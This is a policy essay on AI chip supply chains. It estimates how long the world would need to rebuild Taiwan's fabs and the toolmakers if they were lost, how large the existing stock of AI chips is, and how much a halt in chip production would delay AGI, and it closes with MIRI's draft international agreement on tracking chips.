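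China's own chipmaking supply chain is still weak in lithography, the most important area. Chinese suppliers provided only 18 percent of lithography equipment in 2025, mostly for older chips and packaging. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak." The controls may have delayed China's advanced chips by several years, but also brought forward the date when China no longer needs foreign suppliers. If AGI arrives by 2030, the delay will have mattered more, but if it takes until the 2040s, a mature Chinese supply chain could matter more.

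### A country outside a worldwide halt

China has had help that a country refusing to join a worldwide halt would mostly lack. Nvidia kept making chips that Chinese companies could buy, rent or smuggle, and American developers kept releasing better models for them to distill. ASML kept servicing many of the machines in Chinese fabs. If the rest of the world stopped production, existing chips and models would remain, but the supply of better ones would end. In this respect, a halt could slow such a country more than export controls have slowed China.

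But a halt would also make that country's fabs more valuable. China could become the main source of new AI chips without catching up with TSMC, because TSMC would have stopped. Under the 2027 scenarios, China could make 1.2 million to 6 million Ascend chips a year if it had enough memory. Even if each matched an H100, which is a generous assumption, China would need about 3 to 13 years to add as much compute as the whole world had in operation at the end of 2025. That is slow by today's standards, but nobody else would be adding compute.

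Engineers would also be easier to recruit during a halt. The Shenzhen team relied on ASML retirees, and recruiters reportedly approached current employees too. If a halt closed ASML, thousands of experienced engineers would need new jobs. Governments could pay them to stay or employ them to maintain supervised machines, but either would be a continuing expense.

The controls also suggest that political support for denial may not last. The United States imposed broad restrictions on AI chips in October 2022 and agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China little more than three years later, even though the restrictions applied only to a rival and left American companies free to grow. A worldwide halt would require governments to give up their own chips as well. It has also been hard to keep allies united, as the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act shows.

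Using the chokepoints against China now may weaken them as a way to stop AGI later. Each new restriction gives China another reason to develop suppliers that the United States and its allies do not control. If China succeeds, those governments will have less to withhold or to offer in a negotiation.

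## Losing Taiwan's fabs and the time to rebuild

Analysts have studied the loss of Taiwan's chip production more than any other large fab closure, because China might invade or blockade the island. A war would be a catastrophe, with many deaths and a worldwide recession. But studying the scenario helps estimate how long the world would need to replace its most important fabs, and therefore how long closing them could delay AGI development.

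A 2022 forum essay on what a war in Taiwan would mean for AI predicted that replacing the island's chip industry would cost trillions of dollars and that world production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. In the essay, a policy director at the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, said money would not be enough, because new fabs elsewhere would take at least a few years and would struggle to match TSMC's yields without Taiwan's engineers. The director expected the world to end up at least a decade behind.

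Losing the fabs would cut off a supply that has been doubling the world's AI compute about every 18 months, or faster. To double it in that time, fabs have to make as much computing power in 18 months as in all the years before. One reader, who wondered how much the loss would matter given all the chips already made, found this too extreme to believe, but it is roughly true of AI chips. At that pace, chips from the last two years would make up 60 percent of the total, and their actual share is probably higher.

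### How much the world would lose

The essay's forecast looks too pessimistic about chips in general. Industry figures in Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock* put Taiwan's share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 18 percent, the same as South Korea's. The other 82 percent would survive, although the essay argues that fabs elsewhere, including Samsung's and Intel's, need Taiwanese inputs that would take years to replace.

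AI would lose much more, because TSMC has the vast majority of leading-edge capacity and essentially all the CoWoS packaging that joins processors to their memory. South Korea could keep making most of the world's HBM, but there would be few processors to attach it to. China would probably not gain the lost capacity. The essay argues that an invader could not run TSMC's fabs, because many TSMC engineers would leave or refuse to cooperate and ASML would stop sending its engineers.

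Estimates of the replacement cost differ almost tenfold. In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would cost $350 billion and take at least three years. Dan Kim, formerly chief economist of the US office that hands out chip subsidies, said in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that the office's $39 billion could not free the United States from depending on China and Taiwan, but that $3 trillion might.

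Kim was speaking loosely and about every kind of chip. TSMC's spending suggests that its newest fabs would cost hundreds of billions of dollars to replace, not trillions. It invested $101 billion in the three years through 2025 and planned another $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. AI companies would not need all of those fabs either, since most of the fabs' output goes into other products. If AI companies outbid phone makers for the remaining capacity, they could recover well before the rest of the electronics industry.

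### Arizona, from announcement to volume production

In 2020, TSMC announced that it would build its first advanced American fab in Phoenix, Arizona, and it began construction the next year. When the first machines arrived in December 2022, TSMC (2022) expected to start production in 2024. Trouble with construction labor led it to postpone the target to 2025, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024), but volume production began in late 2024. That was about four and a half years after the announcement and two years after the first machines arrived.

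Early yields at TSMC's Arizona plant were higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. But TSMC was copying a process it had already mastered at home, and it could send experienced engineers to help. Arizona therefore shows how fast TSMC can copy a fab when Taiwan is intact, and replacing one after Taiwan is lost would be harder.

The second Arizona fab has taken longer. Construction had begun by December 2022, and TSMC planned to start production in 2026, but later postponed it to 2027 or 2028. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that TSMC had moved the date up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that by October TSMC was installing machines and aiming for the third quarter of 2027. If TSMC meets that target, the fab will have taken almost five years from the start of construction to production.

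| Arizona fab | Construction | First machines | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Began in 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second | Began by December 2022 | Second half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Third | Began in spring 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By 2030 (planned) |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | No date found | By 2030 (planned) |
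| Fifth | Began in December 2026 | No date found | No date at groundbreaking |

Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the date for the third fab's machines, and Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) covers its groundbreaking. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported in January 2026 that TSMC wanted its third through sixth fabs in production by 2030. But GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the company gave no production date when it broke ground on the fifth in December.

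TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona for 12 fabs and packaging plants, or about $22 billion per plant, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Even with a very large budget, strong demand and a supportive government, the best-prepared company in the industry expects to need about ten years from its first announcement to get a handful of fabs running in a new country. However, it has not been building at wartime speed, and it has been expanding in Taiwan at the same time.

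### How long each step takes

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, meaning to raise output toward full volume (from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). That makes three to five years in all, and Wei insisted that there were "no shortcuts." The Arizona projects allow a rough breakdown:

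| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Choosing and preparing a site | Up to a year |
| Constructing the building, until machines can move in | One and a half to two and a half years, sometimes longer |
| Waiting for EUV machines after ordering | 12 to 18 months, mostly during construction |
| Installing machines | Several months |
| Trial production and qualification | Up to a year |
| Reaching normal yield and full volume | One to two years, overlapping with trial production |

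Once the building and its main systems are complete, the company installs more equipment to control the indoor environment. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, the company then checks that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before moving in the production machines. Many machines take hours or days to install and tune, but an EUV machine takes months.

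After that, engineers have to make hundreds of steps work together. They run trial wafers, look for defects, adjust the machines and try again. Once all the machines are in place, qualifying the production lines and ramping up can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). Much of the delay comes from waiting for wafers to pass through the fab. If a wafer takes three months, engineers can run many experiments side by side, but they can complete only four rounds a year when each round depends on the results of the last.

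Companies can shorten some of the rebuilding time. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* describes a reported plan to build faster in the United States. TSMC builds even faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, which is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. But some of the preparation may have come before the announcement, and the new fab will be close to TSMC's existing 3-nanometer fabs and their engineers. TSMC would lose these advantages if it lost Taiwan.

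The Japanese company Rapidus is a better example of building without TSMC. Founded in 2022 with government support, it licensed 2-nanometer technology from IBM, broke ground in September 2023 and started a trial line in April 2025. It planned to begin mass production in 2027, five years after its founding. That would be very fast for a newcomer, but the difficult part is making large numbers of good chips at a reasonable cost. Rapidus could also buy machines from ASML and the other toolmakers, so its schedule doesn't show how long rebuilding would take without them.

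### An earthquake and a helium shortage

On April 3, 2024, Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, a magnitude 7.2, struck near Hualien on the east coast. TSMC's fabs kept their power and suffered no structural damage, and its EUV machines were unharmed. The company said that more than 70 percent of its machines were working again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. It had to throw away some unfinished wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

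In 2026, the Iran war cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Fabs need helium and have no good substitute for it. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

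Yet ten weeks into the shortage, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found little effect on chipmakers. TSMC recycles 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, keeps large stocks and has contracts with several suppliers. Using customs data, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) found that the United States had become the main source for all three by July. TSMC raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year from above 30 percent in April to about 44 percent in October.

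The helium shortage resembles the resin shortage of 1993, when an alarming loss of supply also had little effect on production. Taiwan kept its buildings, machines and workers in both 2024 and 2026, so neither event shows what would happen if it lost them. The two events do show that chipmakers recover quickly from lesser disruptions, and that a supply can look more fragile than it is when a high share of imports comes from one country.

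### If only Taiwan's fabs were lost

TSMC's Arizona plant would survive and could still supply some AI chips. TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs to process more than 600,000 wafers a year in total. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. If 100,000 wafers, about a sixth of the planned output, went to AI and 70 percent of the processors worked, Arizona would make about 4.2 million a year. That equals roughly a fifth of all the AI compute sold through 2025.

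Packaging would delay the recovery of AI chip production. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and Electronics360 reported that the company's two planned packaging plants there would begin operating by 2028. Some AI chip designers were already considering Intel's competing method, EMIB, in 2026, but they would have to adapt their products to it. The supply of new AI chips could therefore fall close to zero for a year or more, even with a working processor fab in Arizona.

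TSMC's customers would immediately turn to Samsung and Intel, but the two companies could not simply take over TSMC's orders. Kim contrasts processors with memory, which the three big makers build to common standards so that buyers can switch between them. Designers adapt a processor to one foundry's process, and Kim says that qualifying a chip at a new fab takes two to three years, by which time emergency fabs might be nearly ready.

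Other constraints would probably slow rebuilding more than the supply of EUV machines. If 200 of the world's roughly 365 machines were in Taiwan, ASML could replace almost all of them with its planned output for 2027 and 2028. Many of the new machines would otherwise have gone to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so other chipmakers could get them sooner. AI chip production might begin to recover after one or two years and return to its old level after four to six.

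### If every leading-edge fab were lost

If Taiwan's fabs were lost, TSMC's Arizona fabs, Samsung and Intel could not fill the gap, but ASML and other toolmakers would still be working and experienced engineers would still be alive. By Wei's figures, the first replacement fabs would reach full volume in three to five years. Replacing all 365 EUV machines would take ASML about three and a half years at its planned rates, and much of that could happen while the fabs were being built.

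Builders would have more trouble. TSMC had nearly 25 projects under way in October 2026, so one company can build many plants at once. But it planned 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad. If every country started building at once, all of them would compete for the same specialist contractors, machines and engineers. Output might take six to eight years to return to its old level.

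Older fabs could supply AI developers with weaker new chips before Taiwan's fabs were rebuilt. They could make these with DUV machines, as SMIC does, once their engineers had learned the process. Until then, China would be the main source of new AI processors.

### If the toolmakers were lost too

Without ASML and its main suppliers, new fabs would have no EUV machines to install. ASML's history suggests that a successor would need roughly a decade if it had to reproduce the optics and light source as well. Builders could have fabs ready by then, but installing the machines and improving yields would take another year or two. The first leading-edge chips might come after 10 to 12 years. Output might take even longer to return to its old level, because a new toolmaker would make only a few machines a year at first.

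Older fabs would soften this loss too, for as long as they could maintain their DUV machines.

| Plants lost | First leading-edge chips | Return to former output |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's fabs in Taiwan | One to two years for AI chips, because of packaging | Four to six years |
| All leading-edge fabs | Three to five years | Six to eight years |
| Leading-edge fabs and toolmakers | Ten to twelve years | Longer, perhaps fifteen years |

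These are rough estimates, and they assume that governments and companies want to rebuild as fast as they can. AI chip production has been growing so quickly that even a return to former output would leave it far below where it would otherwise have been.

### What would speed up or slow down rebuilding

The time to rebuild probably depends most on people. Technicians can learn an entry-level job in two or three months, but engineers need years of practice to find out why a new process produces bad chips. The forum essay reports that TSMC's leaders regard Taiwan as the center of the company's knowledge, from which they can send engineers to solve problems elsewhere. ASML also keeps its own engineers near TSMC's fabs. If most of these engineers escaped a war, other countries could hire them and recover much faster. If they were trapped or killed, even a finished fab might stand half idle while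 its staff learned what TSMC's engineers had already known.

Kim similarly argues that surviving plants, even small ones, give a country's engineers a working process to start from. A country that has no fab for a given kind of chip must first build one and then spend about two years acquiring the know-how. Chip designs are the easiest thing to save, but they are only useful with a fab that can make the chips.

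Dependence on Taiwanese suppliers could delay even the surviving plants. When Kim asked suppliers in Taiwan to follow TSMC to the United States, they said to come back when there was a third fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan. Each new Arizona fab makes a local supply chain more attractive, so the plants should become less dependent on Taiwan over the next few years.

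Emergency money would help with construction, staff and parallel projects. TSMC brought its second Arizona fab forward by at least several months because customers asked. Governments facing a severe shortage could do more, such as waiving permits or paying ASML's other customers to give up their machines. But ASML already expects demand to exceed what it can make, so money alone would not quickly produce many more EUV machines.

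The Samsung engineer cited earlier also expects AI to speed up factory design, planning, staff training and the search for the causes of defects. Engineers have historically needed one to two years to improve yields on a leading-edge process, and better analysis might save a good part of that. But concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and trial wafers still take months. AI might cut a five-year project to four years, or perhaps three, but is unlikely to cut it to one unless it also finds a much faster way to build and test machines.

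### Testing the ten-year estimate

The *If Anyone Builds It* team estimates that replicating the chip supply chain would take more than a decade, but this holds only if the toolmakers are gone. Losing fabs alone, even all the leading-edge ones, would probably delay the first new chips by three to five years. The forum essay's estimate of 15 years also holds only if much more than Taiwan's buildings and machines is lost.

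China's long effort to build its own EUV machines supports the longer estimate for a country that cannot buy them. Rapidus went from its founding to a trial line in less than three years because it could buy them. A ten-year halt would therefore have to include ASML and its suppliers, as well as the older fabs that can make AI chips without EUV.

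## If chip production stopped today

If every leading-edge fab closed, developers would probably wait three to five years for new AI chips. Until then they would be limited to the working AI chips that already exist. The delay to AGI would therefore depend on how many of those chips there are, how fast they wear out and how much more developers could learn to do with them.

### How many chips there are

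Researchers count the stock in H100-equivalents, so a chip that is 2.3 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. This measure ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips. For most of Epoch AI's estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

Cumulative sales of AI chips tripled in 2025, to 20 million H100-equivalents. An estimated 16 million were in operation at the end of the year, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

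The stock has grown a lot since then. The five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, designers would ship about 11 million in the last quarter of 2026, and the total sold would have reached about 50 million by early December. Allowing three months for installation, roughly 40 million of those would be in operation.

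Other figures are close to this estimate. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If that was the year to September 2026, the total sold rose from 16 million to about 42 million, which matches the extrapolation for that date. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centers had 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of 44 million, well above the extrapolation's figure of about 33 million for that month. But Liang's count includes sites still under construction, which probably explains much of the difference.

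Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, so growth has slowed. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Compute from Google's chips is still growing much faster than the average. Broadcom, which produces them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of compute in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

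### Who owns and uses them

Google had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, most likely about 660,000. Including the smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 8 percent.

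AI compute is also concentrated by country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over about four fifths of the stock.

Much of the existing AI computing power sits in a few very large data centers. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 1 million, and the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, exceeds that. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

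The companies with the most advanced models use less than half of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
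| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Together these come to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million then in operation. The rest ran smaller developers' models, social media feeds and many other things. If production stopped, the leading developers could keep growing by outbidding those users. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it agreed to rent a whole data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year. That gave Anthropic more compute without adding any to the world's total.

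If the five developers doubled their share to 76 percent during a halt while a quarter of all chips failed, they would still have about 50 percent more compute than when it began. They could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could nearly double its research compute if it stopped serving users, though it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

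### How long the chips would last

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years, though the figure is disputed. Owners retire chips because they break, or because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity. After a halt, there would be no newer chips to buy, so owners would probably keep their chips longer than they do now.

If 10 percent of the chips failed each year, 73 percent would remain after three years, and it would take six and a half years to lose half. At 20 percent a year, about half would remain after three years. If chips lasted three years on average and failed at a steady rate, 37 percent would remain after three years.

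Compute may not decline at a steady rate after a halt, because most of the chips are new. When a stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of it is less than a year old and 84 percent is less than two. If every chip lasted exactly six years, only 6 percent of the compute would be lost in the first three years and the rest in the next three, including 60 percent in the sixth year alone. If every chip lasted exactly three years, none would be left after three years. Real chips fail at many different ages, so the decline would be smoother, but it could still start slowly and then speed up.

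Owners could also repair servers with parts from broken ones. How far they could take this would depend on what production governments had stopped. Besides AI chips, data centers need memory, network equipment and power electronics, which would remain available under a ban on AI chips alone but would gradually become scarce if all the fabs closed.

### What the chips could train

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of these per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and up to twice as many in 8-bit. Assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of the 16-bit speed. A run of C FLOP on N chips then takes

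seconds = C / (N × 0.4 × 10^15)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when it was one of the best models for mathematics and programming. The table compares a run of that size with one 125 times larger.

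| Chips | Run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 28 hours | 145 days |
| 1 million H100s | 3 hours | 14 days |

Ten thousand H100s are 0.02% of the chips sold so far. In a full year, a site with a million H100s could complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, 25 times larger than the bigger run in the table. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with that much compute could simultaneously do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

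These times cover only the final training run, and developers also need compute for the experiments that come before it. But they would have years to do both, and a halt in chip production would not interrupt a run already under way.

Developers also use the existing stock of chips to run finished models. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year when compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

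### Three years under three policies

This section compares three cases over three years. In the first, nobody intervenes. In the second, ASML stops selling EUV machines, and fabs keep making AI chips at today's rate. In the third, all AI chip production stops.

Assume that the world starts with 50 million H100-equivalents, that designers currently ship another 45 million a year, and that 10 percent of all chips fail each year. Without a halt, shipments grow 2.5-fold a year. Assume also that algorithmic progress triples what developers can do with the same chips each year, a 27-fold gain after three years. Multiplying the stock of chips by this gain gives "effective compute," the amount of compute needed to achieve the same results with today's algorithms.

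| Policy | Stock after three years | Compared with today | Effective compute compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 690 million | 14 times | About 370 times |
| EUV sales stop, chip output stays flat | 150 million | 3 times | About 80 times |
| AI chip production stops | 36 million | 0.73 times | About 20 times |

A complete halt would leave developers with about one nineteenth of the compute they would otherwise have. Their effective compute would still grow 20-fold, because the gains from better algorithms would far exceed the losses from chips breaking. Without a halt, developers would reach that level in about a year and a half. On these assumptions, stopping production would cut the speed of AI progress roughly in half.

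Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that compute at the leading developers can keep growing fourfold a year for long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If spending leveled off in 2027, the first case would look much more like the second, and a halt in EUV sales would make much less difference. The second case assumes flat output, which may be too low. If fabs doubled output to 90 million a year by making fewer chips for phones and other products, the stock would grow more than fivefold.

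The starting figures are uncertain, but the results depend far more on the assumption about algorithms. If the true stock were 30 million and output were proportionally lower, every ratio in the table would stay the same.

### Whether algorithms would keep improving

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. AI researchers were getting more and better chips throughout the study period, so the figure doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if the supply of new chips stopped.

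There are good reasons to expect slower progress. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs. A halt would freeze the number of experiments developers could run, while the easiest improvements would run out. Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. The transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grew as developers used more compute. A developer who never got more chips would miss some of the benefit of such discoveries and might not notice them at all.

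On the other hand, a halt would freeze the compute for experiments at its current level, which is by far the highest ever. OpenAI had 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, and developers could still learn much more with it. Some improvements also get more out of existing chips. FlashAttention, an example given by the If Anyone Builds It team, rearranges a common calculation to suit the way AI chips work. Developers who couldn't buy chips would have more reason to look for such improvements, and could spend some of their hardware budget on more researchers.

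The Chinese developers described earlier show that scarcity can encourage efficiency, but in a worldwide halt nobody could learn from companies whose compute was still growing.

Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stop suddenly if compute growth slows around 2029, partly because companies can develop new models with a fixed amount of compute. But in that forecast, chips would keep improving and the stock would keep growing for years, so a complete halt in production would be much harsher. Epoch AI also calls growth in compute the main physical trend behind progress at the frontier, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly without that growth.

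The next table shows how much depends on this. It assumes that production has stopped and 10 percent of chips fail each year. The last column gives the time until effective compute reaches 100 times today's level. That level is only an example, since nobody knows how much compute AGI would need. Without a halt, developers would reach it in about 2.3 years.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute after three years | Time to reach 100 times today's |
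|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 20 times | 4.6 years |
| Twofold | 5.8 times | 8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 times | 15 years |
| None | 0.73 times | Never |

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a halt would delay this milestone by a little over two years. At 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be about 13 years, provided governments kept the fabs closed throughout. Halving the pace of algorithmic progress would therefore add more to the delay than halving the number of existing chips, which would add less than a year at the threefold rate.

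A twofold gain seems a reasonable middle estimate for the first few years of a halt, when researchers would have huge amounts of compute and many untested ideas. Progress would probably slow further after that, unless AI took over much of the research.

### AI that does AI research

*If Anyone Builds It* estimates that perhaps hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve AI algorithms, though it says conservative estimates could be much higher. There could be far more AI systems with the same skills. If each needed ten H100s, a million H100s could run 100,000 of them day and night.

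Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AIs do AI research, produce better AIs and far surpass human ability within months or a few years. They note that some independent experts' median forecasts for when AI would automate its own research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The experts made those forecasts in 2025 and presumably assumed that compute would keep growing, so a halt in chip production would probably push the dates back. The halt would have to last well into the 2030s to cover the whole range.

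Whether the loop could run on fixed hardware depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If the speed of progress is proportional to both the square root of research labor and the square root of compute for experiments, a hundred times as much labor would make progress ten times faster, even with no new chips. But if researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, extra labor would add very little, because the new ideas would also have to wait for compute.

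A halt in chip production would probably slow automated AI research without stopping it. AI systems doing research could choose their experiments more carefully, learn more from each one and write faster software for existing chips. But they would also need chips to run, which would leave fewer for testing their ideas. A halt would therefore restrain automated research more than human research, since people don't need chips to think.

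Recent models give a little evidence that AI progress is speeding up. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They say that AI's contributions to its own development could accelerate progress, but caution that this score is a single data point. The score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI researchers and how much came from more chips.

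The effect of a halt would depend heavily on its timing. If production stopped before AI could do most AI research, human researchers would have to find the remaining improvements with a fixed number of chips. If it stopped afterward, developers would already have AI researchers they could copy, and controlling only the supply of new chips would be much less effective. The If Anyone Builds It team argues that AI systems capable of this research would be easy to distribute and might not need much hardware to run, so governments would find AI development much harder to control.

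### Whether today's chips are enough for AGI

The stock of chips is far larger now than in 2022, when a forum reader suggested that existing hardware was plausibly too weak for AGI. Yearly chip output grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in each of the next three years, or more than 90-fold in total, and better algorithms have made each chip more useful.

Part of the case that existing chips are enough to develop AGI is that models can already do difficult work without help, and developers trained every current model on a fraction of those chips. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human input. Hacking skill is not AGI, but the test shows how much a model can do on modest hardware.

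The existing chips could also support much larger training runs than they have so far. As the earlier figures show, a single site could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in two weeks, and the leading developers could take over chips now used for other work. If AGI needs only a few more rounds of ordinary improvement, the existing stock is probably large enough.

Comparisons with the brain are less helpful. A million H100s can perform about 10^21 operations per second, which is a thousand times Gwern's lowest estimate for brain emulation but far below the highest.

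Developers' behavior, however, suggests that existing chips may not be enough. They are spending enormous sums on more chips, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026, which suggests that they are short of compute even now. Some of that demand comes from customers and is weak evidence of how much compute AGI would need. But developers also spend heavily on research, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought they already had all the hardware they needed. Past progress also came as compute grew rapidly, so nobody has seen how far the field would get without that growth.

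Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They therefore suggest capping new training runs below the size of R1's, and their plan covers existing chips as well as new ones. Today's chips may be too few for AGI, but relying on that would be reckless because there are so many of them and algorithms have been improving so fast. A halt in production alone would probably delay AGI by several years if algorithmic progress slowed a lot, and perhaps by only two if it didn't.

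A halt would still make control of the existing chips much more effective. At the current rate, fabs could replace half of the world's AI compute in about seven months. If production stopped, a government that shut down a data center would reduce the world's compute for as long as the halt lasted.

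## MIRI's draft agreement on chip production and existing chips

The most detailed plan to control both new and existing AI chips comes from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement, with notes on each of its fifteen articles. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, explains that the plan starts with hardware because governments would find software considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the chips that train AI pass through a few bottlenecks, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

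The plan is a pivotal process, since governments would adopt it in stages and enforce it together. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But Scher and colleagues, who wrote the agreement, want to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

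### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and adjust technical limits. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions needed only a majority. The newer design needs fewer governments to agree and is built around the two leading AI powers, because no agreement would work without them.

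The council would not initially include Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea, which have jurisdiction over TSMC, ASML and most HBM production. Scher and colleagues would let countries with particular leverage over AI development join it later. For Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, they suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

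### Rules for new chips

Under the article on production, the technical body would track every AI chip from the fab to a declared data center. It would monitor the production of processors and HBM, then packaging, testing and assembly. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. The council could also cap yearly production at a level that replaced aging chips and allowed modest growth, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

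The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer:

| Product | Buyer in a member country | Buyer outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval presumed, with tracking | Denial presumed |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Consensus of the council | Denial presumed |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Authorization required |

"Advanced" here means 28 nanometers or finer, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. A country that stayed out of the agreement could therefore have trouble buying ordinary electronics as well as AI chips.

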